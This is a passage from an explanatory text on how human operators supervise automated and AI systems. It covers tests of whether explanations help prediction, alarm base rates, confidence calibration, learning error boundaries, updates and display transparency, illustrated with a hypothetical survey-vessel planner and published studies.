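The same tests can measure whether an explanation helps. People make predictions with and without it, and the gain is the difference:

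gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose an operator correctly predicts the planner's behaviour in 24 of 40 cases (60 percent) without explanations and in 28 of 40 (70 percent) with them, a gain of 10 percentage points.

The explanations may have done some harm that this figure doesn't show. They might have corrected seven wrong predictions and spoiled three right ones. If those three all involved fishing gear, the company might be better off without the explanations. The gain could also be luck. If the explanations had no effect and each changed answer was equally likely to become right or wrong, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. The company would need more operators and cases. It would also need a control group that answers twice without explanations, in case people improve with practice.

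### Recording confidence and choosing the cases

Testers should ask how confident the operator is in each prediction. An operator who is wrong but unsure may check a camera or call an engineer, while one who is wrong and certain will probably let the planner run.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A tester who recorded only accuracy would have missed the rise in confidence.

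It helps to count confident mistakes separately, because the operator is unlikely to check them. In the example with 40 cases, the operator made 16 mistakes without explanations and 12 with them. Suppose the operator was confident about 4 of the 16 and 9 of the 12. The explanations would then have reduced total mistakes by a quarter but more than doubled the confident ones.

The choice of test cases can also make an operator's understanding look better than it is. Many participants in Hong and Roth's study predicted that the model would give the same answer as before, which worked well when the new question was close to the original. Without explanations, participants were right 82 percent of the time when the researchers had changed only a quantity word, such as "all" to "some", but 36 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss, when the new question overturned an assumption in the original.

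If the planner repeats its previous manoeuvre in 36 of 40 test cases, an operator who always answers "the same again" will score 90 percent without understanding the planner. If it repeats the manoeuvre in 20 cases and changes it in the other 20, that operator will score 50 percent. The test also needs to balance successes and failures. If the planner handles 98 of every 100 encounters correctly, an operator who believes it never fails will score about 98 percent on a random sample.

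Testers need cases where the planner repeats its earlier response and cases where it changes it, because the two expose different mistakes. Suppose vessel 3 slows down for an ordinary boat, and its planner would wrongly do the same for a boat towing a net but would steer around a boat at anchor. An operator who always expects a repeat will be wrong about the anchored boat. An operator who expects the planner to act like a good sailor will be wrong about the boat towing a net.

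A test with so many failures doesn't show how often the operator would be right at sea, so testers should report results for ordinary cases and failures separately. Frequent failures also make operators more alert. To find out whether operators notice a failure they aren't expecting, the tester would have to hide a rare one in a long simulation.

### Using language models in place of people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use a language model instead. The model reads the explanations and tries to predict what another AI system will do. If its accuracy rises, the researchers conclude that the explanations are useful.

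Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that the language model can often do well without using the explanations. They asked four models to predict the output of programs that classify text, for instance by working out a person's profession from a short biography. The program had misclassified half of the test cases, so a model that always gave the correct category would score 50 percent. On several datasets, one of the models scored over 70 percent with only a description of the task and the names of the categories, without any explanations or examples of the program's behaviour. It must therefore have matched at least 40 percent of the program's mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both.

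Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against that label. Both methods led to the same average score of 71.2 percent. Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly solved the classification task themselves, although they don't claim that the explanations had no influence. The explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

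One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another problem. They wrote a fake explanation that revealed which category each label stood for but nothing about how the program worked, and it beat every real explanation method they tested.

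An explanation can also improve predictions by conveying facts about the task. In their study of different kinds of explanation, Hong and Roth gave a language model one system's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict the answers of that system and of others. Reasoning from one Llama model raised exact matches by 24.0 percentage points for predictions of that model's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions of two other systems' answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the questions rather than about Llama.

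The same thing could happen with the survey vessels. A language model that has read the rules for avoiding collisions at sea could predict most of the planner's manoeuvres from those rules. So could an experienced sailor, but the company needs to know whether either can tell when the planner will break them. An automated test should therefore include some checks:

- Run it without any explanation, and with a fake one that only gives away the labels.
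- Swap in an explanation from a different system. If it helps just as much, the gain is not due to better knowledge of the system under test.
- Include many of the system's mistakes, and tasks that the language model can't easily solve alone.
- Use several language models and report the results for each. In the study by Poché and colleagues, explanations slightly helped three of the four models, while the fourth showed the opposite pattern.

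Poché and colleagues tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters, which did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

Language models also do not necessarily make the same predictions as people. In Hong and Roth's experiment with 28 people, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched the participants' only about 60 percent of the time, when random guessing would match about 50 percent. The survey company could use an automated test to compare dozens of draft explanations and drop the ones that add nothing, but it would still have to test the people who will operate the vessels to find out whether a display meets the pass mark.

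## Accuracy, stated confidence and predictable errors

An AI system can mislead its operator about the world, about itself, or about how likely it is to be right. These faults can occur separately, so a designer needs a different check for each. If the planner on vessel 3 fails to detect the trawler's net and lists only "boat", it accurately reports what it has detected but misleads the operator about what is in the water.

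| What is wrong | What the display shows | What is the case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | "Survey line clear" | A net lies across the line | A camera image, or a call to the trawler |
| The report of the system's own state or actions | "Turning to port" | The rudder has jammed | The compass heading |
| The stated confidence | "99% sure the line is clear" | When the planner shows 99%, it is right 80% of the time | A record of past statements and their outcomes |

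An operator can detect a wrong output or a wrong self-report from one observation, but needs many observations to detect wrong confidence. Even a planner that is right to show 99 percent confidence will be wrong in about one such case out of a hundred, so a single error doesn't establish that its confidence was wrong.

### Evidence from outside the system

An operator who sees only the planner's output can't check it. If the planner hasn't detected the net, its list of hazards, its predicted track and its explanation of that track will all omit the net and be consistent with one another. The Therac-25's screen misled its operators in much the same way.

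To check the account, the operator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the part of the system that might be wrong:

- Sensors show what is happening now. A compass reveals that vessel 3 isn't turning, whatever the planner reports.
- Logs show what the system did. A log that the planner writes about itself may repeat its mistakes, so the rudder's own controller should record the commands it received and the angle of the rudder.
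- Test results show how often the system fails and in what conditions, but not whether it is failing at this moment.

The National Academies single out systems that can't detect when they are near the limits of what they can do. Such a system can't warn its operator, who therefore needs another source of warning.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether extra evidence helps people catch a wrong recommendation. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to approve or abort a probe's landing. All saw six charts describing the proposed trajectory. Some first saw data the computer also used: the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Everyone made a decision, saw the computer's recommendation,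 and could then change their mind.

In one phase, with 90 participants, the computer was right only 60 percent of the time. It failed in particular weather conditions, which participants had to discover for themselves. People who had seen the background information were significantly less likely to agree with the computer when it was wrong. Participants with the most information still agreed with it in roughly 40 percent of those cases, and they also found the task more demanding.

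The participants had the same data as the computer, so they could check its conclusions but not the data itself. Similarly, if a dirty lens hides a net from the planner's camera, an operator watching that feed can't see the net either and would need a second camera to find it.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, can also make independent evidence less effective. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the system's might reduce this bias. The Mars experiment can't show whether this works, because every participant gave their own judgement first.

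### When most alerts are false

Suppose the survey company installs an alert for dangerous encounters with other boats. The alert fires in 95 percent of dangerous encounters and in 5 percent of safe ones, and 1 encounter in 200 is dangerous. In 4,000 encounters, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 19 | 199 | 218 |
| Alert stays silent | 1 | 3,781 | 3,782 |
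| Total | 20 | 3,980 | 4,000 |

Only 19 of the 218 alerts are genuine, or about 8.7 percent. The same figure comes from the rates alone:

(0.95 × 0.005) ÷ (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995) ≈ 0.087

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 percent accuracy, since the alert is right in 3,800 of the 4,000 encounters. A broken alert that never fired would be right in 3,980, or 99.5 percent.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

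Catching every danger would hardly improve the vessel alert, because still only 20 of 219 alerts would be genuine. Cutting false alarms would help much more. If the alert fired in only 0.5 percent of safe encounters, it would produce about 20 false alarms, and nearly half of all alerts would be genuine. A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which causes more missed dangers, or by waiting for more certainty, which delays the alert.

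A second detector can also help if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. Suppose the existing alert uses a camera, and the company adds a radar alert with the same error rates. Both would fire in about 18 of the 20 dangerous encounters (0.95 × 0.95 × 20) and in about 10 of the 3,980 safe ones (0.05 × 0.05 × 3,980). About 64 percent of double alerts would then be genuine. If both alerts used the same camera and always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 8.7 percent. Most real pairs fall between these two cases, since conditions such as heavy rain can impair a camera and a radar at once.

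### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert when it sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well while it is silent. The vessel alert warrants very little compliance but almost complete reliance, since all is well 3,781 out of 3,782 times when it is silent. People don't always treat compliance and reliance separately.

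In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures, ten of which occurred. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. A third group's alert produced three false alarms and one miss, while a fourth group's produced three misses and one false alarm.

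| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected at busy moments | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to first look at the gauges at busy moments | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges at quiet moments | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Pilots whose alert gave false alarms were slow to look when it sounded. Those whose alert missed failures looked immediately, but also spent more time watching the gauges in case it missed another. At busy moments, both groups detected fewer failures than pilots who had no alert, although at quiet moments all the pilots detected every failure. With only about ten pilots per group and few failures, the exact percentages are uncertain.

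*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested alerts that made many more errors. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching for a gauge to leave its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One alert had 32 false alarms and no misses, and another had 32 misses and no false alarms.

False alarms did more harm than misses. Students took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure when their alert gave false alarms, 0.88 seconds when it missed failures, and 0.82 seconds when they had no alert. Misses didn't slow their response to the alerts that did sound. False alarms also made students worse at the joystick task while the alert was silent, apparently because they were checking the gauge even though this alert never missed a failure. So false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced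 only reliance. In another experiment, misses also reduced compliance slightly.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and lose trust in the alert as a whole. In their experiment, 40 of the 72 alerts in the false-alarm group were genuine. Fewer than one in eleven vessel alerts would be genuine, so the operator would have a much better reason to ignore them.

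A designer may still decide to accept many false alarms, because a missed detection could lead to a death and a false alarm takes up a few seconds of the operator's time. In that case the alert should come with a quick way to check it, such as a camera view that opens automatically on the right boat.

### Measuring stated confidence

A system can display a confidence level instead of only sounding an alert. This confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. If the planner shows "70 percent sure that the line is clear" in 100 encounters, the line should be clear in about 70 of them.

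To measure this, testers sort the statements into groups with similar confidence. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (*n* ÷ *N*) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here *n* is the number of statements in the group and *N* is the total. Suppose the planner shows 90 percent confidence on 200 occasions and is right on 150 of them (75 percent), and shows 60 percent confidence on 100 occasions and is right on 60 of them (60 percent). The calibration error is (200/300 × 0.15) + (100/300 × 0) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

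To be useful, confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. Testers call the second property discrimination. Since 199 of 200 encounters are safe, a planner that showed "99.5 percent safe" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the operator wouldn't know which encounters to watch. Testers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

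The display must also make clear what the confidence refers to. The National Academies, drawing on a model by Endsley and Jones, distinguish uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen and whether an action will work. The planner might assign a probability of 95 percent to an echo being a boat, 60 percent to the boat trawling and 50 percent to the line being clear in three minutes. A single figure of 70 percent would not show the operator that the most important question to settle is whether the boat has a net.

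### How people read a language model's confidence

Language models usually convey confidence through their wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

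The three models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the explanations had an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The choice of questions may account for some of that overconfidence. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of them. Anyone who expected the models to do as well as usual would have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions less easily explains why people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

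In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure" and "I am somewhat sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. Both calibration and discrimination improved.

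However, the participants' own answers didn't improve, because most participants didn't know enough to find better ones. An operator who learns that the planner is unsure also needs a way to find out more.

The models in that study are now several generations old, but stated confidence remains a problem. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) presented a model with cases in which it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of them when it used words, in 27 percent when it could decline to answer, and in 80 percent when it gave a number. Numbers were much less reliable than words in this test, even though they look more precise. However, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that earlier research found that people attach widely varying probabilities to the same verbal expression.

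For the survey vessels, a safer figure would come from the planner's record, such as "right in 188 of the last 200 encounters with trawlers". Even that figure would mislead operators if conditions had changed or the company had updated the planner since.

People can learn how far to rely on a model if they find out when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants gave an answer, received advice from a language model and could then change their answer. In trials without feedback, the advice led participants to change 89 percent of their low-confidence answers and 44 percent of their high-confidence ones. When participants learned the right answers, they adjusted their reliance to the quality of the model's advice. But an unhelpful model still persuaded them 61 percent of the time when they had been unsure.

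An operator at sea may never learn whether a route that seemed to work was the best one. The company could give some of this feedback in debriefings by showing operators which of the planner's decisions were wrong.

### Learning where a system fails

One system can be much easier to supervise than another with the same accuracy. Suppose planners A and B each fail in 20 of 1,000 encounters. Planner A fails only when a boat is towing gear, while planner B fails at random. An operator could watch planner A closely whenever a boat was towing gear and might catch 18 of its 20 failures. To do as well with planner B, the operator would have to watch all 1,000 encounters just as closely. Even a planner that failed only 10 times could leave more failures uncaught than the two left with planner A, if those 10 came without warning.

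In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn to predict such failures. They use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In their online game, an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, the player could accept Marvin's judgement or press a button that computed the right answer. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for using the button.

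With these payments, accepting Marvin's judgement is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80 percent of the time, because 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) is positive only when *p*, the probability that Marvin is right, is above 0.8. Players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves, since the game assigned defects by an arbitrary rule. To earn money, they had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

Most players gradually learned when Marvin was likely to be wrong. In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and realised only after about 45 rounds that colour didn't matter.

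Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features, because each mistake then had more possible explanations.

The researchers also varied how consistently Marvin made its mistakes. In some games it was wrong about only 85 or 70 percent of difficult objects and always right about the others. Players still improved over time, but they took longer to learn when to trust Marvin if it was sometimes right about difficult objects. When Marvin was wrong about 85 percent of difficult objects and 15 percent of the others, about half the players made the right choice throughout.

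The payments may have contributed to this last result. When Marvin was right about 85 percent of ordinary objects, accepting its judgement earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right. Players therefore had little reason to stop pressing the button. They also found out after every choice whether it was correct, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers, so vessel operators would probably learn more slowly.

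Based on these results, Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes give up a little accuracy for simpler and more consistent errors. Whether this helps depends on whether the operator can see the signs that an error is likely. If the planner fails only with boats towing gear, but the operator can't tell from the display which boats those are, the failures will seem random.

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors. For single mistakes, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. That inference works when judging a human trainee, but it can mislead the operator of a system whose mistakes don't follow human ideas of difficulty.

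### Updates that break the mental model

An update can make a system more accurate but its operators worse at supervising it. Suppose the company replaces planner A with a version that fails in 10 of 1,000 encounters, half as many as before. Two of the failures involve fishing gear, and eight involve ferries in fog, which the old version handled correctly. Operators still watch for trawlers and catch both failures involving fishing gear, but they have learned to trust the planner with ferries and miss all eight of the others, so uncaught failures rise from two to eight.

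In a companion paper, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Their experiments showed that a more accurate but less compatible version can make the person and the AI perform worse together. They proposed penalising new errors during training, so that the updated system avoids failing where users have learned to trust it.

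For the new planner, compatibility is 972 out of 980, or 99.2 percent. The company would learn more from a list of the eight new failures than from this figure. It could then warn operators about ferries in fog, or delay the update until the developers had fixed the problem.

Operators of language models often have less information to work with. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, point out that providers often don't disclose the details of updates that change a model's responses. The same prompt can also produce different responses, and a model may handle similar prompts inconsistently. Liao and Vaughan conclude that forming a general understanding of how such a model behaves may be difficult or even impossible. In the terms of the Marvin experiments, the model's error boundary is partly random and changes over time.

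A team that relies on a coding agent can keep a fixed set of its own tasks and run each one several times after every update. Tasks that used to succeed and now fail show where the team's mental model is out of date.

### Telling operators about known failures

Telling operators about a predictable failure does not always prevent an accident. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), researchers told drivers about the limitations of a car's automation and their duty to supervise it. The drivers then spent 30 minutes on a test track, during which the automation worked almost perfectly. At the end, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it.

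Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many evidently expected the car to avoid the object. Another analysis of the same 76 drivers found that all those who crashed had high trust in the automation. The warning may have helped some of the 55 who avoided the object, but for the others it didn't outweigh half an hour of good performance by the automation.

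Explaining how a system works can fail too. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those given a description of how the assistant worked understood it better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that such descriptions do harm, but it does show that a person can understand a system's structure without becoming better at catching its mistakes.

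The National Academies cite a review which found that information about a system's reliability helps people adjust how much they depend on it. In both experiments on alerts, the researchers told participants whether to expect more false alarms or more misses, and those told to expect more misses watched the gauges more closely. But they also experienced the misses as they worked, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of experience.

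A warning is probably more useful if it specifies something the operator can see and an action to take. A vessel operator can act on "The planner can't detect nets, so take over if a trawler comes within 500 metres of the line", but not on "The planner has limitations". The display can also repeat the specific warning when a trawler approaches. Operators should also practise taking over in a simulator, after the planner has performed well for long enough that they have begun to expect it to work.

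## How much of the system's working to display

The display for vessel 3 could show only "2 knots". It could add that the planner is giving way to a boat, that the vessel will speed up again in about three minutes, and that the planner estimates a 60 percent chance that the boat is trawling. It could also list every route the planner rejected, with a score for each. Researchers use the term automation transparency for showing operators what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Most of their experiments compare a less transparent display with a more transparent one.

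A fuller display takes longer to read. Suppose the operator checks the four vessels in turn and spends 3 seconds on each. A round takes 12 seconds, so the operator sees a change on any one vessel 6 seconds late on average. If the fuller display raises the time per vessel to 12 seconds, the average delay is 24 seconds, and a vessel moving at 7 km/h travels about 47 metres before the operator sees the change, up from 12. The extra information is worth having only if it improves the operator's decisions by more than the delay harms them.

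### What 17 experiments found

Van de Merwe and colleagues chose the 17 experiments in their 2022 review from 1,575 articles. Each experiment compared more and less transparent versions of a system in safety-critical work. About half concerned military tasks. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and in 12 experiments the participants were students or others without expertise in the task.

Nine of the 17 studies measured SA, and in those nine, transparency either improved it or made no measurable difference. For example, showing a drone's past, present and projected flight path improved SA. In another experiment, a robot reported that it saw an obstacle and was turning away from it. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve SA, perhaps because people could already infer the reason.

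Workload rose in only two experiments. In one, participants looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

Transparency also helped people decide when to use a system's advice. In three experiments, participants became better at telling good proposals from bad ones. In three others, the accuracy of their decisions did not differ, and no experiment showed a decline. People also tended to respond faster, though not in every experiment.

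The benefits depended on the operator's role.

| Role | SA | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving proposals (6 experiments) | Measured once: better on SAGAT, unchanged on SART | Unchanged | Mostly better at judging proposals; mixed results for speed |
| Supervising and stepping in (5) | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one experiment | Mostly better, with an exception in a nuclear control room |
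| Monitoring only (6) | Better in some, unchanged in others | Mixed | Hardly measured, because participants had nothing to do but watch |

Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the sizes of these effects because many of the papers reported too few statistics. They could only note the direction of each result, which can mislead when samples are small. An experiment with 10 people will often miss a real benefit, so finding "no difference" is weak evidence that the extra information was useless.

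These experiments also don't clearly show which information helped. All 17 increased the amount of information, typically by adding predictions to a display that already gave reasons. An improvement after the last addition might therefore depend on the earlier information too, so designers can't assume that predictions would work as well without reasons.

### Judging plans for drones

The evidence for displaying more of the system's working is most favourable for people who approve plans. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants had to defend a base by giving orders to several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a main plan and a second choice. Every participant used three versions of the display. The simplest showed basic information about the plans, the next added the agent's reasons,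 and the fullest added predicted outcomes and uncertainty.

With more transparency, participants accepted more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the incorrect ones. Neither their own ratings nor their eye movements indicated a higher workload, and they took no longer to decide. Greater trust in the agent would not by itself explain both improvements, because it would have led participants to accept more of the incorrect recommendations too.

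A newer experiment with uncrewed vehicles, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), had similar results. Participants with the more transparent display used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload. Telling them whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make their decisions more accurate.

Other experiments on approving plans have been less encouraging. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more transparency did not improve decision accuracy or change workload, but participants checked the automation less. The paper counts this as a benefit because it saved time. That is reasonable if accuracy holds up, but an operator who checks less may miss kinds of mistakes that did not occur in the experiment. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent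 Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, cite a study in which transparency made people less accurate because they agreed with the automation too readily.

*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged whether part of a hydraulic system needed replacing now, soon or not at all. A machine-learning system advised them and showed a graph of the measurements that had counted most towards its advice, the decision rules it had followed, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the rationale improved the students' performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the advice. An experiment in which 24 people try every display has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so this one could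 easily have missed a smaller difference.

### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

A person approving a plan can read the explanation before anything happens, but supervisors have to read it while the system is running. The best evidence on supervisors comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

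The first two concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as a controller that regulates a single process or an interlock that blocks an unsafe action. Ordinary control-room displays can hide this activity. The researchers showed it next to the relevant component, added displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and gave spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. Crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the task less complex.

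Crews rated their SA higher only in the second experiment, when the spoken messages identified both the failed equipment and the cause of the failure. Messages that identified only the failed equipment did not have this effect. These were SART ratings, so they may reflect the crews' confidence more than their knowledge. The improvements in detection and response time, however, did not depend on self-ratings.

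In the third experiment, a single automated system carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold, and the crews watched it and stepped in when necessary. Two additional displays showed which step the system was on, what it had done, what it would do next and whether there were any alerts. The displays did not change the crews' SA, workload or achievement of goals, but crews with them detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information than crews without them.

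Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that the crews may not have had the capacity to watch both the plant and the automation. This is plausible, but the location of the information may not be the whole explanation, because the third experiment also used a different kind of automation from the first two, and those two had some dedicated displays as well. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude more cautiously that designers should not assume that what works for individual components will also work for a system that runs a whole procedure.

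The vessel planner is more like the system in the third experiment because it carries out a whole survey. A second screen describing the planner's steps could keep the operator from looking at the chart, where the trawler appears. The company could test whether location matters by showing one group of operators the planner's reasons on the chart and another group the same reasons on a separate screen.

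### What happens when researchers pool the results

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found much more positive results than those from the nuclear plant. Across the pooled experiments (81 by Rajabiyazdi's count), transparency had a large benefit for the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium benefit for their speed. It also improved SA and made people depend on the automation more, which is useful when the automation is better than the person but harmful when the person needs to overrule it.

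Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* reached a more sceptical conclusion by pooling only comparable studies, each of which added one type of information to a display. An experiment that adds a battery reading should not be averaged with one that adds reasons, predictions and uncertainty all at once, because the average would not describe the effect of either. Ten comparable studies had measured task performance, and they did not support the conclusion that transparency improves it on average.

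Ten studies are too few to rule out a benefit, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed whether journals had left unfavourable results unpublished. If they had, the true average would probably be lower than the published one, and the large effect in the bigger analysis might shrink too. The two analyses also address different questions, since many experiments in the larger one may have added several types of information at once.

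A designer could not predict the effect of a new display from the average effect alone, even if that average were reliable. Suppose transparency improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations on average, but the true effect varies across systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the effects follow a bell curve, transparency would make performance worse in about 21 percent of systems, so the survey company would still have to test its own display.

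### Newer experiments with ships and aircraft

An operator can learn about a system's reasoning before the work starts, which leaves the screen free for other things. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) studied this in a simple simulation of ship navigation. Participants had to avoid another ship by turning left or right, and an aid called Caskade recommended a direction. It was correct in 28 of the 32 cases that needed a turn.

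In an earlier version of the experiment, participants followed 89 percent of the recommendations to turn right but only 63 percent of those to turn left. They had learned the collision-avoidance rules, which favour passing behind the other ship, usually by turning right. When they ignored advice to turn left, the ships passed much closer together.

For the new version, Pharmer and colleagues made the aid take the rules into account and told participants that it did. People followed its advice more often and avoided collisions more safely. But because the aid and the instructions changed together, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the explanation. The participants were psychology students working at home, with none of the training of a ship's officer.

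In a second experiment, half the participants also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation. This did not improve their performance or make them better at deciding when to follow the aid. Together with the similar result for uncrewed vehicles, this suggests that showing a confidence level does little to help operators on its own.

The evidence from aircraft is harder to interpret. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a desktop simulation with four simultaneous tasks, including keeping a target centred and managing fuel. When the system estimated that an aviator had too much to do, it either offered to take over a task or took it over automatically. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change.

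Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and reduced SA, and recommended hiding it by default. Their table of average scores supports only part of this. With the panel, comprehension fell from 0.78 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but projection rose from 0.29 to 0.63. The aviators' workload ratings were almost identical, at 61.0 out of 100 with the panel and 61.4 without it. Multitasking efficiency, which the researchers treat as the strongest sign of harm, was higher with the panel. Unless the table contains an error, the experiment is poor evidence for hiding the panel.

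The results were clearer for the method of transferring control. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when aviators decided whether to hand over a task, and 0.64 when the system took it over without their approval. This difference was more than twice that between sessions with and without the panel.

### When more information makes people worse

Bhaskara, who reviewed several of these experiments for Australia's Department of Defence, found that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome. One reason may be that people have to find the useful item among all the others.

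Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw only the model's inputs and its estimate, while others also saw its formula, including how much each feature, such as floor area or the number of bathrooms, added to the price. The models used either two features or eight, and made the same predictions whether or not participants saw the formula.

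People who saw the two-feature model's formula were better at anticipating its predictions. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the large mistakes the model made on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted them from how unusual the apartment was. Similarly, an operator trying to work out why a planner scored route A at 0.82 and route B at 0.79 could overlook the trawler.

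The Mars landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion, because background information helped people reject wrong recommendations. It had two phases, each with 90 people in six groups. Some groups never saw the background information, some only viewed it, and some viewed it and answered questions about it. The groups also differed in whether they only viewed the charts of the proposed trajectory or had to mark each chart as good, bad or maybe.

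In the first phase, the computer was always right. Before seeing its recommendation, people without the background information made decisions that matched it about 60 to 85 percent of the time, and people with the information did so about 80 to 95 percent of the time. After they saw the recommendation, average agreement was around 90 percent in all conditions. A tester who looked only at these final decisions would have concluded that the background information made no difference.

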